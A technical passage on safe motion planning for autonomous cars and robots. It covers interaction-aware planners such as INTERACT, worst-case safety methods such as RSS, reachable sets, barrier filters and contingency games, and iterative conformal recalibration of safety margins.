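A planner that chooses from a list of complete paths must settle on several seconds of driving at once. Tree search lets it leave part of the decision until later. The planner branches over the car's options for the first second or two, predicts the reactions to each, and branches again from every result. It can then plan to edge forward and merge only if the other driver makes room. Five options at each of three stages already produce 125 sequences to examine. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026), in *INTERACT*, note that existing planners limit either the depth of the tree (TPP and DTPP) or its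 width (HYPE).

Planners can also refine a path continuously. Because a neural network is differentiable, the planner can compute how a small change in its path would change the predicted reaction, then shift the path to improve its objective. Sadigh and colleagues used this method with a reward model instead of a neural network.

A planner that searches for the plan with the best predicted outcome tends to favour plans for which the predictor is too optimistic. Suppose five plans would all leave the same true gap, and the predictor's errors for them are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The plan with the largest predicted gap will, on average, leave a gap 0.58 m smaller than predicted. Comparing more plans increases this error. Engineers should therefore calibrate the safety margin on the errors for plans that the planner actually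 chose, since the average error over all plans is smaller.

### INTERACT

INTERACT, published in September 2026, limits how far the planner can search from a plan for which it has a prediction. Its designers assume that other drivers react mainly to what the ego car is trying to do, such as merging early at high speed, and hardly at all to the exact path. One prediction can then serve a whole group of similar plans. The planner works in four steps:

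1. Combine the current and neighbouring lanes with five speed profiles, and select five clearly different paths, called anchors, each four seconds long.
2. Predict the other agents' reactions to each anchor.
3. Refine each anchor by drawing 24 random variations, keeping the best six, and drawing again around those, for ten rounds.
4. Carry out the refined plan with the highest score.

During refinement, plan $u$ near anchor $x_i$ has the value

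$$J_i(u) = S(u, \hat y_i) - \lambda\, d(u, x_i),$$

where $S$ scores safety, comfort and progress against the predicted reactions $\hat y_i$, and $d$ is the average distance between the plan and its anchor. The penalty with weight $\lambda$ creates what Distelzweig and colleagues call a trust region, which keeps the plan close enough to the anchor for the prediction to apply. The planner evaluates 1,200 plans this way but needs only five predictions.

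INTERACT predicts with SMART, an existing network that generates everyone's movements in half-second pieces. After each piece, INTERACT replaces the ego car's generated movement with the one from the anchor. Distelzweig and colleagues call this exact conditioning, but by Tang and colleagues' definition it imposes the path rather than conditioning on it. Conditioning would give more weight to futures in which a human driver would have chosen that path. Replacing the movement doesn't change those weights, so the ego car's later moves don't leak into the predictions of what others do earlier.

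Distelzweig and colleagues tested the planner on nuPlan, a driving simulator built from real driving logs, and interPlan, a set of harder hand-made scenarios. In these tests, the other vehicles react to the ego car. The table compares the planner's scores, out of 100, with the best score the paper lists for any other planner. PDM-Closed assumes that other vehicles keep a constant velocity, and BIBeR-CV uses the same assumption to filter plans before it applies learned reactions. TerraZero learned to drive by playing against copies of itself and has no separate predictor.

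| Test set | INTERACT | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|
| Val14 (1,118 varied scenarios) | 93.2 | 94.2 (TerraZero) |
| Test14-random | 92.5 | 93.0 (BIBeR-CV) |
| Test14-hard | 85.3 | 83.0 (BIBeR-CV) |
| Dynamic-10 (200 interactive scenarios) | 94.7 | 91.5 (PDM-Closed) |
| interPlan lane changes (30 scenarios) | 89.1 | 84.5 (BIBeR-CV) |
| interPlan (80 scenarios) | 58.3 | 70.9 (TerraZero) |
| interPlan, full set (335 scenarios) | 79.1 | 71.3 (TerraZero) |

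INTERACT leads on most of the interactive sets but is well behind on the 80-scenario version of interPlan. TerraZero has no reported score on several of the sets where INTERACT leads.

To find out how much the ego path contributes, Distelzweig and colleagues gave the same planner predictions that ignore it. The score barely changed on Test14-hard, rising by 0.14 points, but fell by 4.4 points on the lane changes. That loss came entirely from slower progress, as the safety scores stayed the same. Conditioning therefore helped the car get through traffic sooner but did not make it safer, and the evidence for faster progress comes from only 30 scenarios. Removing the anchors lowered the scores much more, by 13.4 points on Test14-hard and 12.2 on the lane changes.

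Without the trust-region penalty, the car made more progress on Test14-hard, but its score for keeping enough time before a possible collision fell by 6.3 points there and by 6.7 on the lane changes. This is consistent with the search exploiting errors in predictions made for a different path.

These results support limiting refinement, but they test the assumption about intentions only indirectly. The assumption fails for the hesitant pedestrian described earlier, whose decision changes with a tiny difference in the car's speed. Distelzweig and colleagues suggest adapting the size of the trust region to how sensitive the predicted reactions are to the ego path. A fixed limit also doesn't protect the car if the other driver fails to give way to the anchor itself, so the planner still needs the kind of fallback described in the next section.

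### Better predictions and better driving

Huang and colleagues found that conditional prediction brought their planner's choices closer to those of human drivers. With it, the planner did almost as well as when it knew exactly where the other agents went. But they compared its plans with recorded paths and never carried them out, so no other agent could react to the planner's choices. The test shows that the planner imitates people well when its predictions are good, which is weaker evidence of safety than driving safely in traffic that responds to it.

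When planners do control the car in simulation, more sophisticated predictions often bring little benefit. PDM-Closed, which assumes other agents keep a constant velocity, scores 92.1 on Val14, while DTPP, which searches a tree with learned reactions, scores 66.1. These planners differ in many other ways. The INTERACT comparison is more informative because it changes only the predictions. In that comparison, learned predictions without the ego path scored 1.4 points higher than constant velocity on Test14-hard and 0.6 points lower on the lane changes.

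Wang, Lavoie and colleagues give a general reason for such results in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025). Researchers usually develop and test predictors in isolation, using recordings and perfect sensor data, so improvements may not carry over to the complete system.

The timing of an error may matter more than its average size. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to read predictions and plans from the internal activations of driving networks. In near-collisions, the networks often registered the critical vehicle too late. When the researchers altered the activations to correct a mistaken prediction, the plan they read out became safer. This is evidence that predictions affect plans inside the network, but it does not show that the resulting drive would be safer. The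 networks also drove worse after the researchers removed random vehicles from the scene, which should have made driving easier, apparently because the networks had learned to rely on vehicles that did not matter.

### Predictions in crowds

*From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023) reports the best-known negative result for robots among pedestrians. The robot crossed a 3.6 by 4.5 m space using MPC with either constant-velocity predictions or S-GAN, a neural network that generates possible paths for everyone in the scene. In some trials three people walked naturally, and in others a single person ignored the robot or suddenly turned back.

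With 20 generated samples per prediction, S-GAN had a lower average error than the constant-velocity model in all three conditions (0.26 m against 0.39 m when people walked naturally). But the robot's smallest distance from people and its time to reach the goal did not differ significantly between the two models.

The difference in accuracy may be smaller than it looks. Poddar and colleagues' graphs show the error of the best of the 20 samples, but a planner cannot know in advance which sample will be best. If the averages use the same measure, it is fairer to compare constant velocity with S-GAN limited to one sample. That version of S-GAN was slightly better than constant velocity when people walked naturally (0.36 m) and worse in the other two conditions. The robot chose among only ten directions and looked one second ahead, so better predictions had few chances to change its decision.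 With 10 or 20 trials per method in each condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement.

It also did not test ego-conditioned prediction, because S-GAN predicts the robot's path along with everyone else's from their past movements and does not take the robot's plan as an input. When MPC chose a different path from the one S-GAN had predicted for the robot, the predictions for the people no longer matched the situation. Poddar and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the predicted path, but suspect that other terms in the cost function sometimes outweighed it.

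In their larger follow-up to this experiment, Stratton and colleagues found that lower prediction error was associated with slightly lower productivity, both for the people and for the team including the robot. The team was more productive with a robot that ignored people than with a robot using either model that allowed for cooperation. The robot that ignored people moved at no more than 0.3 m/s, so people could easily avoid it. The result should therefore not be applied to faster machines.

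Part of the explanation is the lack of cooperation described earlier, which Stratton and colleagues measured by how far each side changed course to avoid a future collision. People on average moved slightly towards a collision at the Michigan site, where the robot weighed 25 kg, and slightly away from one at the Toulouse site, where it weighed 227 kg. The cooperative planner CoHAN's predictions were off by an average of 0.95 m in Toulouse and 1.51 m in Michigan, where predicting that everybody would stand still was more accurate (1.44 m). The sites differed in other ways too, so the robot's size may not be the only cause.

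The average error also doesn't show what kind of mistake a predictor makes. If it underestimates a person's speed, the robot may try to pass in front and block the way, whereas if it overestimates the speed by the same amount, the robot may pass behind with room to spare. A team choosing between predictors should therefore run each one in the team's own planner, among people who can respond. Because a new predictor changes the controller, the team also needs to repeat the calibration runs.

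## Staying safe whatever the others do

A planner that relies on a response model is unsafe whenever the model wrongly predicts that someone will yield. Designers can instead assume a limit on other agents' behaviour, such as a top walking speed, and require the car to be safe for every behaviour within that limit. The safety guarantee then needs no response model, and it still holds if the controller changes, as long as other agents stay within the limit around the new one. The strongest assumption in common use is that everyone follows traffic rules, and one of the weakest is that agents stay below a top speed.

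### If everyone keeps the rules

No controller can rule out every collision. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car surrounded by others, which can do nothing if one swerves into it. The paper proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) instead of a guarantee against all collisions. RSS, developed at the company Mobileye, is a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care. It formalises five rules: don't run into the car ahead, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where the view is blocked, and prevent an accident if you can do so without causing another.

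For one car behind another, RSS defines a smallest safe gap:

$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+ .$$

The rear car drives at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. During its response time $\rho$, the rear car accelerates at no more than $a$, then brakes at no less than $b_{\min}$. The front car brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$. The bracket with the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. If both cars drive at 20 m/s, with $\rho = 0.5$ s, $a = 2$, $b_{\min} = 5$ and $b_{\max} = 8$ m/s², the safe gap is about 29 m.

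When the gap falls below this value, the rear car has $\rho$ seconds to respond. It must then brake at a rate of at least $b_{\min}$ until the gap is safe again. The proof is by induction. The formula leaves just enough room for the response, so the cars cannot touch before the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes too small.

A single car is guaranteed never to hit the car ahead, as long as the car ahead does not reverse or brake harder than $b_{\max}$. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur on a road whose lanes are all parallel if every car always responds properly. They extend the definitions to junctions and pedestrians by giving some routes priority over others. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains a computer-checked proof for the lengthwise direction in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that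 combine discrete decisions with continuous motion.

RSS also takes little compute, because it does not have to solve for every agent's plan together, as equilibrium planning does. It sets a separate limit on the ego car's acceleration for each nearby car, and the ego car obeys the strictest one.

The guarantee fails if the front car brakes harder than assumed. If it brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe gap in the example is 34 m, so a rear car that kept 29 m could crash. Allowing for a front car that stops instantly would require a gap of 54 m, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that normal traffic could not flow under that assumption. They want regulators to set the assumed values.

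RSS also relies on other drivers to respond. It lets the ego car merge in front of a driver who then has to brake, if that driver can brake within the agreed limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the stricter rule that a lane change must not disturb anyone else, because a car that followed it would block traffic. If the other driver fails to brake, the ego car must try to avoid the collision without endangering anyone else, but this may be impossible.

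The assumptions about pedestrians are stronger still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that someone standing on a residential street accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second, then brakes at the same rate. That person moves 50 cm in total, so the car only needs to stay that far away. Someone who steps out and keeps walking breaks this assumption within a second or so. At a crossing where the pedestrian has a red light, the car may drive at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car hits them but is not responsible under RSS. RSS therefore guarantees that the car does not cause a collision, which is weaker than guaranteeing that none occurs.

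### Every position the others could reach

Set-based verification allows for anything other agents might do within stated limits, whether or not they respond to the car. It computes each agent's forward reachable set, which contains every position the agent could occupy at a given future time. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) guarantees safety for all the behaviours and uncertainties in its model if the space the car occupies never overlaps the space others might occupy.

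These sets grow with time, so a planner cannot verify a whole journey at once. It verifies a short plan that ends in a fail-safe manoeuvre, usually a stop:

1. Propose a plan for the next moment, followed by a fail-safe manoeuvre.
2. Compute the others' reachable sets up to the end of that manoeuvre.
3. If the car stays clear of them throughout, carry out the first part of the plan.
4. If it does not, adjust the plan and check again. If no plan passes, carry out the fail-safe manoeuvre from the previous cycle.

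The car begins with a verified fail-safe manoeuvre, and in each cycle it either finds a new one or uses the one it has. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes this induction and the drawback of planning a gentler stop. The stop takes longer, so the sets of positions other road users could reach grow larger and more plans fail the check.

The limits on what other agents can do can come from physics or from law. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* uses traffic rules to guarantee what it calls legal safety, which means that the car never causes an accident, whatever others do within the rules. The guarantee does not cover a driver who runs a red light. It covers a cyclist whom the sensors miss only if the planner also computes reachable sets for agents that might be hidden from view.

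*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) compares reachable sets with ordinary prediction in a highway simulator whose other cars respond to the ego car. A language model ranks driving actions such as slowing down or changing lane. The system takes the highest-ranked action that passes a reachability check, or brakes if none does. Each version drove 30 runs in each of three traffic settings.

| Version | Runs without a collision | Steps spent on fail-safe braking | Distance travelled |
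|---|---|---|---|
| Others keep a constant velocity | 73–83% | 7% | 94–114 m |
| Reachable sets | 100% | 4–8% | 86–114 m |
| Reachable sets and traffic rules | 100% | 26–27% | 70–86 m |

Using reachable sets eliminated the collisions and reduced the distance travelled by 1% to 12%. Adding formal traffic rules to the check reduced the distance further, mostly because the ego car started many runs too close to the car ahead and had to brake first. The test was mild because each run lasted six seconds and the other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model, so it provides little evidence of how often real drivers would leave the sets.

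### A worst-case opponent

A forward reachable set contains mutually exclusive futures. A pedestrian might go left or right, and the car's plan has to avoid both paths, even though in practice the car would see which way they went and adjust. A reach-avoid game accounts for these adjustments. It models the other agent as an opponent trying to cause a failure, and solving it means looking for a policy that succeeds anyway.

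Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, define the value of a state $x$ by

$$V(x) = \max\Big\{g(x),\; \min\big\{l(x),\; \min_{u_R}\max_{u_H} V(x^+)\big\}\Big\} .$$

A positive $g(x)$ means a failure such as a collision has occurred, and $l(x) \le 0$ means the robot has reached its target. The robot chooses action $u_R$, the human replies with $u_H$, and $x^+$ is the next state. The outer maximum marks every failure as lost. The minimum marks a state as won if the robot is at its target or has an action that leads to a won state whatever the human does.

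From any state with $V(x) \le 0$, the robot can reach its target without a failure, whichever allowed actions the human takes. The guarantee no longer holds if the human takes an action outside the allowed set, or if the model of how the robot or the human moves is wrong.

There may be no state from which a controller can guarantee that the car reaches its target without failure. If a pedestrian can stand in front of the car forever, for example, no controller can guarantee that the car crosses the junction. The designer can drop the target and require only that the car avoids failure, but then a car that never moves may meet the requirement.

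Derajić notes that solving the avoidance problem exactly for each newly observed scene takes too much computation for a moving robot, and that solvers which divide the state space into a grid can handle only simple robot models. He instead trains neural networks offline to approximate the value function. They learn a nonnegative amount to subtract from the distance to an obstacle, so an approximation error never places the inside of a known obstacle in the safe set. An error can still label a state as safe when the robot is moving too fast to stop.

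### At rest before any contact

Someone can always walk into a stationary robot. Passive safety requires only that the robot is at rest if contact occurs. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, write it as

$$v_r \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \lVert p_r - p_o \rVert > 0 ,$$

where $v_r$ is the robot's speed, $p_r$ its position and $p_o$ the position of any obstacle. They assume only that obstacles move no faster than some speed $V$. An obstacle may head in any direction and turn at any time.

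Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s, takes 0.5 s to react and brakes at 5 m/s². It covers 5 m before the brakes act and 10 m while braking, so it needs 15 m and 2.5 s to stop. A pedestrian who moves at up to 1.5 m/s can reach anything within 3.75 m in that time. If the pedestrian might walk straight towards the car, it has to decide to stop while they are still 18.75 m apart. For a car that does not speed up during its reaction time $\varepsilon$, the general condition is

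$$\lVert p_r - p_o \rVert > \frac{v_r^2}{2b} + \frac{V v_r}{b} + \varepsilon\,(v_r + V) = 10 + 3 + 5.75 = 18.75 \text{ m},$$

where $b$ is the braking rate. If the car might accelerate at 2 m/s² during the delay, the full version of the formula gives 21.4 m. Mitsch and colleagues proved with the theorem prover KeYmaera that a robot which starts at rest, and brakes whenever it cannot meet the condition, is passively safe. Their proof holds for every value of the speeds, the delay and the braking rate.

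The guarantee fails if the car brakes less hard than assumed. On a wet road that reduces braking to 3 m/s², the car needs 21.7 m and 3.8 s to stop, so the gap has to be 27.4 m. The guarantee also fails if a pedestrian moves faster than $V$. Here $V$ is 1.5 m/s, a walking pace, so someone who starts to run because the car is close would exceed it. The guarantee doesn't require a model of how people respond to the car, but it assumes that they stay within $V$ when they do.

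A passively safe car may still stop across a cycle path right in front of a cyclist. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also prove a stricter property, passive friendly safety, which adds

$$\frac{V^2}{2b_o} + \tau V$$

to the required gap. This is the distance the other agent needs to stop if it reacts within $\tau$ seconds and brakes at $b_o$ or more. For a cyclist who rides at up to 6 m/s, reacts within a second and brakes at 3 m/s², it adds 12 m to the 30 m that passive safety already requires. The theorem shows that the cyclist has a way to stop in time. It can't show that the cyclist will use it.

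### Filtering the planner's actions

A designer can add these guarantees to an existing planner with a safety filter, which passes on the planner's command if it is safe and otherwise replaces it with the closest safe one. Many filters use a control barrier function $h$, which is non-negative on a safe set of states. The filter allows an action $u$ only if

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x) ,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. As $h$ approaches zero, the filter lets it fall more and more slowly. At zero it may not fall at all, so a system that starts in the safe set stays there. Schweppe and Schmuck (2025), in *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction*, call this property forward invariance.

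The braking example gives a barrier function if the reaction time is short enough to ignore. Let $d$ be the gap to a pedestrian who may walk towards the car, and let

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{Vv}{b} .$$

Mitsch and colleagues use the same expression as the invariant in their proof of passive safety. In the worst case the gap closes at $v + V$, and the filter's condition becomes a limit on the car's acceleration:

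$$a \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v+V} - 1\right) .$$

With $\alpha = 1$ per second, a car at 10 m/s may accelerate at up to 2.4 m/s² when the pedestrian is 30 m away. At 24.5 m it can at most hold its speed. It has to brake at 2.8 m/s² at 18 m, and at the full 5 m/s² at 13 m. If the planner already brakes earlier than this, the filter doesn't change its commands.

The guarantee holds only if the car can always carry out the action the filter requires. If a designer sets $h$ to the distance alone, the filter may not intervene until the car would have to brake harder than it can. To avoid this, Derajić trains barrier functions on reachability solutions, and his robots avoided collisions better than robots with geometric or hand-designed safety functions. These results are experimental, and his barriers lack the exact guarantee because they are learned approximations.

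### The cost in caution

The pedestrian could also cover the 3.75 m sideways. If someone is standing on the pavement at a distance $d$ from the strip of road the car will cover, the car is passively safe only if it can stop before they could reach that strip, so its speed $v$ must satisfy $V(0.5 + v/5) \le d$.

| Pedestrian's distance from the car's path | Top speed if they may walk (1.5 m/s) | Top speed if they may run (3 m/s) |
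|---|---|---|
| 3.75 m | 36 km/h | 14 km/h |
| 3 m | 27 km/h | 9 km/h |
| 2 m | 15 km/h | 3 km/h |
| 1 m | 3 km/h | cannot pass |

A car that assumes only that pedestrians move no faster than walking speed would crawl along most shopping streets. Human drivers routinely pass people on the pavement much faster, because they assume nobody will suddenly step out. If pedestrians learn to exploit the car's caution, as in Millard-Ball's crossing game, the car becomes even slower without breaking its safety guarantee.

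Better hardware recovers some of the lost speed. With a delay of 0.2 s and emergency braking at 8 m/s², the car could pass a pedestrian 1 m from its path at 13 km/h instead of 3 km/h. A more exact calculation also helps. Mitsch and colleagues' basic condition draws a box around everything the robot could reach, which is larger than necessary on curves. In their example, a robot drives 4 m around a small circle but is never more than 0.64 m from where it started. Their refined versions measure an obstacle's distance from the curve itself, and use the acceleration the robot has chosen instead of the largest possible.

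Neither change helps much when people stand right beside the road. The designer then has to assume more about them, for example, as in RSS, that people on the pavement stay there while cars have priority. Otherwise the car has to find out what each person intends before committing.

### One first step for two plans

Contingency planning gives the car time to detect whether a pedestrian will yield. The planner prepares a plan for each case and requires both plans to begin with the same actions. They separate at a branching time, when it should be clear which plan the car needs.

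Suppose the car in the braking example is 20 m from a crossing where a pedestrian is standing at the kerb. If the pedestrian's intention will be clear within half a second, the car can hold its speed until then, because it will still be 15 m away and able to stop. If the intention will take a full second to become clear, holding speed would leave only 10 m, which is too short to stop in. Braking gently at 1.8 m/s² during that second slows the car to 8.2 m/s with 10.9 m to go, which is just enough to react and stop. If the pedestrian waits, the car has lost less than 2 m/s.

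Both outcomes are safe if the planner's list of behaviours is complete and the car takes the stopping plan whenever it is still unsure at the branching time. The guarantee fails if the pedestrian waits at first but steps out once the car has committed to driving on.

In a contingency game, the other agents also plan in response to the car. Schweppe and Schmuck let the ego agent solve

$$\min \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, J_\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_{\theta_1,t} = u_{\theta_2,t} \;\text{ for all } \theta_1, \theta_2 \text{ and } t \le t_b ,$$

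with a separate set of safety constraints for each intent $\theta$ that the others might have. Here $b(\theta)$ is the ego agent's belief in that intent, $J_\theta$ the cost of the matching plan and $t_b$ the branching time. A likely intent has more influence on the shared first actions than an unlikely one.

A short-horizon planner of this kind can keep a robot safe from moment to moment and still never get it to its goal. Two warehouse robots might keep giving way to each other, for example. Schweppe and Schmuck's context-triggered contingency games, published in December 2025, add a second layer to prevent this. Before the robot sets off, software turns its task into a game on a graph of situations, or contexts, such as the robot being in room 5 while the other robot is in room 1. The solution lists the moves the robot must never make, those it may make only a limited number of times,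 and those it must eventually make. While the robot drives, each context supplies the goals and constraints for a new contingency game.

The long-term guarantee has the form of a contract. In the running example, the robot fulfils every lasting request to enter a room and never shares room 1 with the other robot, as long as the other robot leaves room 1 when asked. If the other robot doesn't leave, the guarantee no longer holds.

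The lower layer activates some constraints only when the belief in the matching context exceeds a threshold, so the plan may not protect against an unlikely intent. The solver also replaces hard constraints with penalties, which allows small violations but makes it fast. With the longest planning horizon tested, it took 39 milliseconds on average to plan a merge for three cars, while the other solvers took between 0.4 and 1 second.

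Schweppe and Schmuck ran the method on a small wheeled robot that had to enter a room while another robot moved in and out of it. The two robots ended up in the room together unless the ego robot used the contingency game, which let it anticipate the other's arrival, stay out, and enter sooner once the room was free. In a highway simulation, a car using a short-horizon MPC planner cut in front of a faster car and forced it to brake, whereas a car using the contingency game waited for the faster car to pass. Each demonstration covers a single scenario, so they show that the method can work but not how often it fails.

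### Letting a predictor narrow the worst case

Pandya and colleagues keep the worst-case opponent but allow it only actions that a conditional predictor considers plausible. Their method, SLIDE, lets a robot influence a person when it has a safe way out. It builds the person's set of allowed actions in three steps:

1. Give the predictor the robot's intended plan. It returns several possible patterns of human behaviour, each with a probability.
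2. Drop the patterns whose probability is below a threshold $\varepsilon$. For each remaining pattern, take the range of actions that are likely enough under it.
3. Combine these ranges into one set, from which the opponent may choose freely.

The robot's plan changes the predictions, so it also changes what the opponent is allowed to do. If reaching for a bottle makes the person very likely to take a mug, the opponent can no longer compete for the bottle. The game's state includes the robot's current beliefs about the person, so the policy can prepare for changes in those beliefs. The game has 39 dimensions, far too many to solve exactly, so Pandya and colleagues approximate a solution with reinforcement learning.

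SLIDE was tested in simulation with two arms reaching for two mugs and two bottles. The simulated human prefers to take a different type of object from the robot, and switches if the robot seems to be going for the same type. Each method was run for 1,000 trials of up to 15 seconds.

| Method | Trials with a collision | Trials completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
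| Hand-tuned safety filter | 19.1% | 52.3% | 8.9 s |
| Worst-case opponent | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Opponent limited by an ordinary predictor | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE was 27% faster than the worst-case policy, which was trained against an unrestricted opponent. SLIDE collided 19 times and the worst-case policy 14 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The hand-tuned filter, which is closely related to control barrier functions, did badly because it didn't account for the torque limits of the robot's joints. Pandya and colleagues expect that a properly designed filter would come close to the worst-case policy.

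Conditioning on the robot's plan narrowed the set of predicted human actions mostly when there was little interaction. Over all recorded moments, the set covered about 40% of the physically possible range for each joint, compared with over 60% for the ordinary predictor. Around the moments when the human changed goals, it covered 64%, compared with 68% for the ordinary predictor. SLIDE's speed advantage may therefore come as much from reduced caution when the human poses no threat as from influencing the human.

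The guarantee now depends on the person's next action always lying in the predicted set, an assumption Pandya and colleagues call the inference hypothesis. If the person acts outside that set, the robot may already be in a state from which no action is safe. They tested this with two simulated humans absent from the predictor's training data. A stubborn human who never changed goals caused no more collisions than before (1.8%), because the predicted set was wide enough to include stubborn behaviour. An adversarial human, who always went for the object the robot seemed to want, raised the rate to 3.8%. Pandya and colleagues suggest switching to the worst-case policy when the predictions turn out to be poor.

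Even if the hypothesis holds, reinforcement learning only approximates the solution of the game. The policy trained against an unrestricted opponent still collided in 1.4% of trials, whereas an exact solution would never collide when starting from a state it classifies as winning. During training, the predictor also receives a simple plan for reaching the nearest object, which the learned policy may not follow.

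Training on recorded traffic adds a further risk. Pandya and colleagues generated their own training data, but a predictor trained on real drivers may be like the one in the earlier merging example, which put the chance that a driver fails to give way at 1% instead of 30%. With $\varepsilon$ set at 5%, SLIDE would drop failing to give way from the opponent's options, and the car would pull out with no protection against the 30% of drivers who do it.

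A larger set would protect against such errors but make the robot more cautious. Pandya and colleagues propose calibrating the predictor in future work, and cite the conformal planner of Lindemann and colleagues as a way to do it. That calibration would be circular in the same way as a safety margin, because training with the recalibrated sets changes the robot's policy.

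## Recalibrating until the margin and the behaviour settle

After installing a new margin, a team can record how people behave around the car and compute the margin again. The second margin also changes how the car drives, so the team records more runs and computes a third. If the changes shrink from round to round, the process approaches a fixed point, a margin that leads to behaviour requiring that same margin. As before, $Q(m)$ is the margin needed when the car drives with margin $m$, so a fixed point satisfies $Q(m) = m$.

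### Predictions that change what they predict

The theory comes from outside robotics. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied predictions that influence their own outcomes. For example, a bank charges a higher interest rate to applicants it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. If the bank regularly retrains its model on recent data, each new model responds to behaviour that the previous one helped to cause:

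$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_t)}\, \ell(Z;\theta) .$$

Here $D(\theta_t)$ is the distribution of applicants and outcomes while the model with parameters $\theta_t$ is in use, and $\ell$ is the prediction loss. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model.

Suppose some applicants default with probability $0.6 + 0.2p$ when a bank predicts $p$. If the bank first predicts 50%, 70% of them default. It retrains and predicts 70%, and 74% default. After a few more rounds the prediction settles at 75%, where it matches the outcome.

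A stable model is not always the best one. If this bank predicted 83%, about 77% would default, and its average squared error would be slightly lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because the outcome would be less uncertain. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together if people respond weakly and the loss function is well behaved. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest loss.

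A fixed-point margin can have the right coverage and still make the car drive badly. A car that creeps forward may make pedestrians hesitate, and their hesitation may require the large margin that makes the car creep. A brisker car with a small margin might be just as stable.

The theory also assumes that a model produces the same behaviour no matter when the bank uses it. People who learn about a car over several weeks violate this assumption, so the fixed point moves while the team is approaching it.

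### Rounds of recalibration

Binny and Dixit adapted this idea to safety margins in a method they call iterative conformal prediction. The ego agent keeps a separate margin for each of the ten steps in its prediction, which covers one second. Each round has five steps:

1. Drive with the current margins, which are zero at the start, and record $K$ runs.
2. For each prediction step, find the largest error in each run.
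3. Apply split conformal prediction to these errors to compute new margins $\hat q^{(r+1)}$.
4. Move the margins in use part of the way towards the new ones: $q^{(r+1)} = (1-\gamma)\,q^{(r)} + \gamma\,\hat q^{(r+1)}$.
5. Stop if the change is smaller than a threshold $\varphi$, and otherwise start another round.

The smoothing in the fourth step keeps behaviour from changing too abruptly between rounds. Binny and Dixit mostly set $\gamma$ to 0.8 or 0.9, so each round moves the margins most of the way to their new values.

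They give two versions of the stopping rule. One compares the smoothed margins from successive rounds, and the other compares the newly computed margins with those in use. The second is stricter, because smoothing makes every change smaller. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the smoothed margins may move by only 4 cm in a round when the newly computed margins differ from those in use by 20 cm.

### When the margins converge

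Let $D^{(r)}$ be the distribution of runs in round $r$. Calibration turns this distribution into margins, a step written $CP$. Driving with those margins produces a new distribution of runs, a step written $F$. Without smoothing, one full round is therefore

$$D^{(r+1)} = F\big(CP(D^{(r)})\big) .$$

Binny and Dixit measure the difference between two distributions by the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the runs in one distribution to turn it into the other. They make two assumptions:

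$$\lvert CP(D_1) - CP(D_2)\rvert \le L_{CP}\, W_1(D_1, D_2), \qquad W_1\big(F(q_1), F(q_2)\big) \le L_{MPC}\, \lvert q_1 - q_2 \rvert .$$

In words, similar behaviour calls for similar margins, and similar margins bring about similar behaviour. The constant $L_{MPC}$ covers both how much the ego agent changes its driving and how strongly the others respond. Combining the two inequalities gives

$$W_1\big(F(CP(D_1)), F(CP(D_2))\big) \le L_{MPC} L_{CP}\, W_1(D_1, D_2) .$$

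If the product $\delta = L_{MPC} L_{CP}$ is below 1, the sequence of distributions converges to a unique fixed point by Banach's fixed-point theorem. Each round multiplies the distance between any two distributions by at most $\delta$, so the change from one round to the next shrinks at least as fast as $\delta^r$. These changes have a finite sum, so the sequence converges. The fixed point is unique because a round would bring two different fixed points closer together, yet by definition it leaves both unchanged.

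The earlier example with 99 errors shows how the margin changes before it settles. Installing a 0.90 m margin there added 0.3 m to every error. If errors keep growing at that rate, by a third of a metre for each metre of margin, then $Q(m) = 0.9 + m/3$. Without smoothing, the rounds go as follows.

| Round | Margin in use | Margin needed for 90% | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 m | 1.20 m | 60% |
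| 2 | 1.20 m | 1.30 m | 80% |
| 3 | 1.30 m | 1.33 m | 87% |
| 4 | 1.33 m | 1.34 m | 89% |
| Limit | 1.35 m | 1.35 m | 90% |

The process converges quickly, but the margin is too small in every round before the limit. If larger margins reduced the errors instead, so that $Q(m) = 0.9 - m/3$, the margins would be 0.90, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.67 m, alternately too large and too small. The theorem guarantees coverage at the fixed point but not in the rounds before it.

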